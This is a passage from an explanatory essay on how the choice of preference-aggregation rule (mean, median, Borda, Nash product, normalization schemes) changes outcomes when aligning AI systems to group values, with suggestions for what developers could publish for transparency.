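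Health services use such figures to decide which treatments to fund. If a service pays up to £20,000 for the equivalent of one year in full health, it would pay up to £15,200 for a year of complete relief from this pain using the mean, but only £11,400 using the median. A treatment that costs £13,000 and provides that relief would qualify only if the service used the mean.

The mean gives extra influence to people with extreme ratings, as the raw sum does in the meal example. But Schneider also points out that under majority voting, tiny benefits to a small majority can outweigh any loss to a large minority. Valuing health states is a useful parallel to the meal example because the public values states that affect other people, much as the twenty judge what the institution should serve everyone.

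Some experiments use one rule to judge the others, so they don't count how often the winner changes between rules. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used answers from 1.3 million Moral Machine users to test whether a simplified model found the same winner as the Borda count. A high score on that test would show that the model is a good substitute for the Borda count, but not that another rule would produce the same winner. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) reports that utilitarian rules did worse than several rank-based rules on Nash welfare, which is the geometric mean of people's utilities. That is unsurprising, since utilitarian rules aren't designed to maximize Nash welfare.

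In practice, changing the rule may not have the intended effect. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a system that predicted how much each person would agree with various AI-written statements, then chose between the statements using the average, the lowest or the product of the predicted scores. When people rated the chosen statements, those chosen to maximize the average had a higher lowest rating than those chosen to maximize the lowest score. Presumably the errors in predicting people's ratings were larger than the differences between the rules.

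None of these studies compares range, variance and rank on the same set of real moral preferences, so they don't show how often those rules disagree. For an operator, it matters more whether the choice of rule changes the outcome of the dispute at hand, which the operator can test.

### What a developer could publish

Outsiders can check a result only if they know which options set the scale. For the meal planner, that means publishing all five policies, including the three that had no chance of winning, and explaining where they came from. A developer who samples responses from a language model should describe how they sampled and how they removed any near-copies. Peitler and Schlag warn about planners who handpick the context, and publishing the list at least makes handpicking visible.

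The rule needs the same treatment, along with details that can change its result, such as the fallback for a Nash product or the handling of ties. So does the choice of whose answers to include. Schneider notes that the British health study excluded 399 participants (12%) for missing values, and argues that those values are unlikely to be missing at random.

Zilberstein and colleagues provide part of a model in their heart-transplant study. They state that averaging people's weights requires a common normalization, and they name two. One divides each person's weights by the square root of the sum of their squares, and the other makes the weights add up to 1. The first method gives a person who cares equally about all six of the study's measures about 2.4 times the total weight of someone who cares about only one, while the second gives them equal totals. Publishing the transplant policy that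 results from each method would let readers see whether the choice affects the policy.

The results under rival rules should include the margins and the changes that would reverse them. A short record for the meal planner might look like this:

| | Published result |
|---|---|
| Rule chosen in advance | Range normalization over policies A to E |
| Result | B beats A by 84 to 80 |
| Raw sum | B |
| Nash product, worst option as fallback | B |
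| Nash product, current menu (A) as fallback | A |
| Variance normalization | A |
| Borda count | A |
| Removing one losing policy | A wins if C is removed |
| Smallest minority for which B wins | 17 of 100 |

Readers would see from this that the decision is fragile. The developer should commit to the rule before seeing the results, because otherwise a full table of rival rules makes it easier to pick whichever one gives the preferred answer.

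*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* shows how to report several rules side by side, with confidence intervals for most of the scores. The intervals show, for example, that the models in third and fourth place are close. A developer working on a moral dispute would need to add rules that use strength of preference, because a table of only ranking rules would have shown every rule favoring A.

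Another possible check is to split the data in two and see whether a rule gives similar results on both halves. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) proposes choosing the rule that is most consistent on this check. In 21 of 25 city elections in the United States, at least one rule gave identical results on both halves, but it wasn't always the same rule. The check is good at exposing results that depend on a few people's answers, but a rule that always picked the first policy on the list would also pass. It can't decide the meal dispute, because if each half contains forty of the eighty and ten of the twenty, every rule gives the same winner in both halves as it does in the whole group.

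The developer should also test how a trained model behaves. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model can have good aggregation properties that the system trained on it lacks. For example, a reward model might score B slightly above A, but the finished planner might still mostly serve A because the model strongly favored A before this training.

In a case this simple, all of this can be published without exposing anyone, because two columns of ratings and the numbers 80 and 20 are enough to recompute every total. Real groups contain many more patterns of ratings, and some patterns belong to only one person, so publishing them could identify that person. A developer could instead give an outside auditor the individual ratings and publish only the totals.
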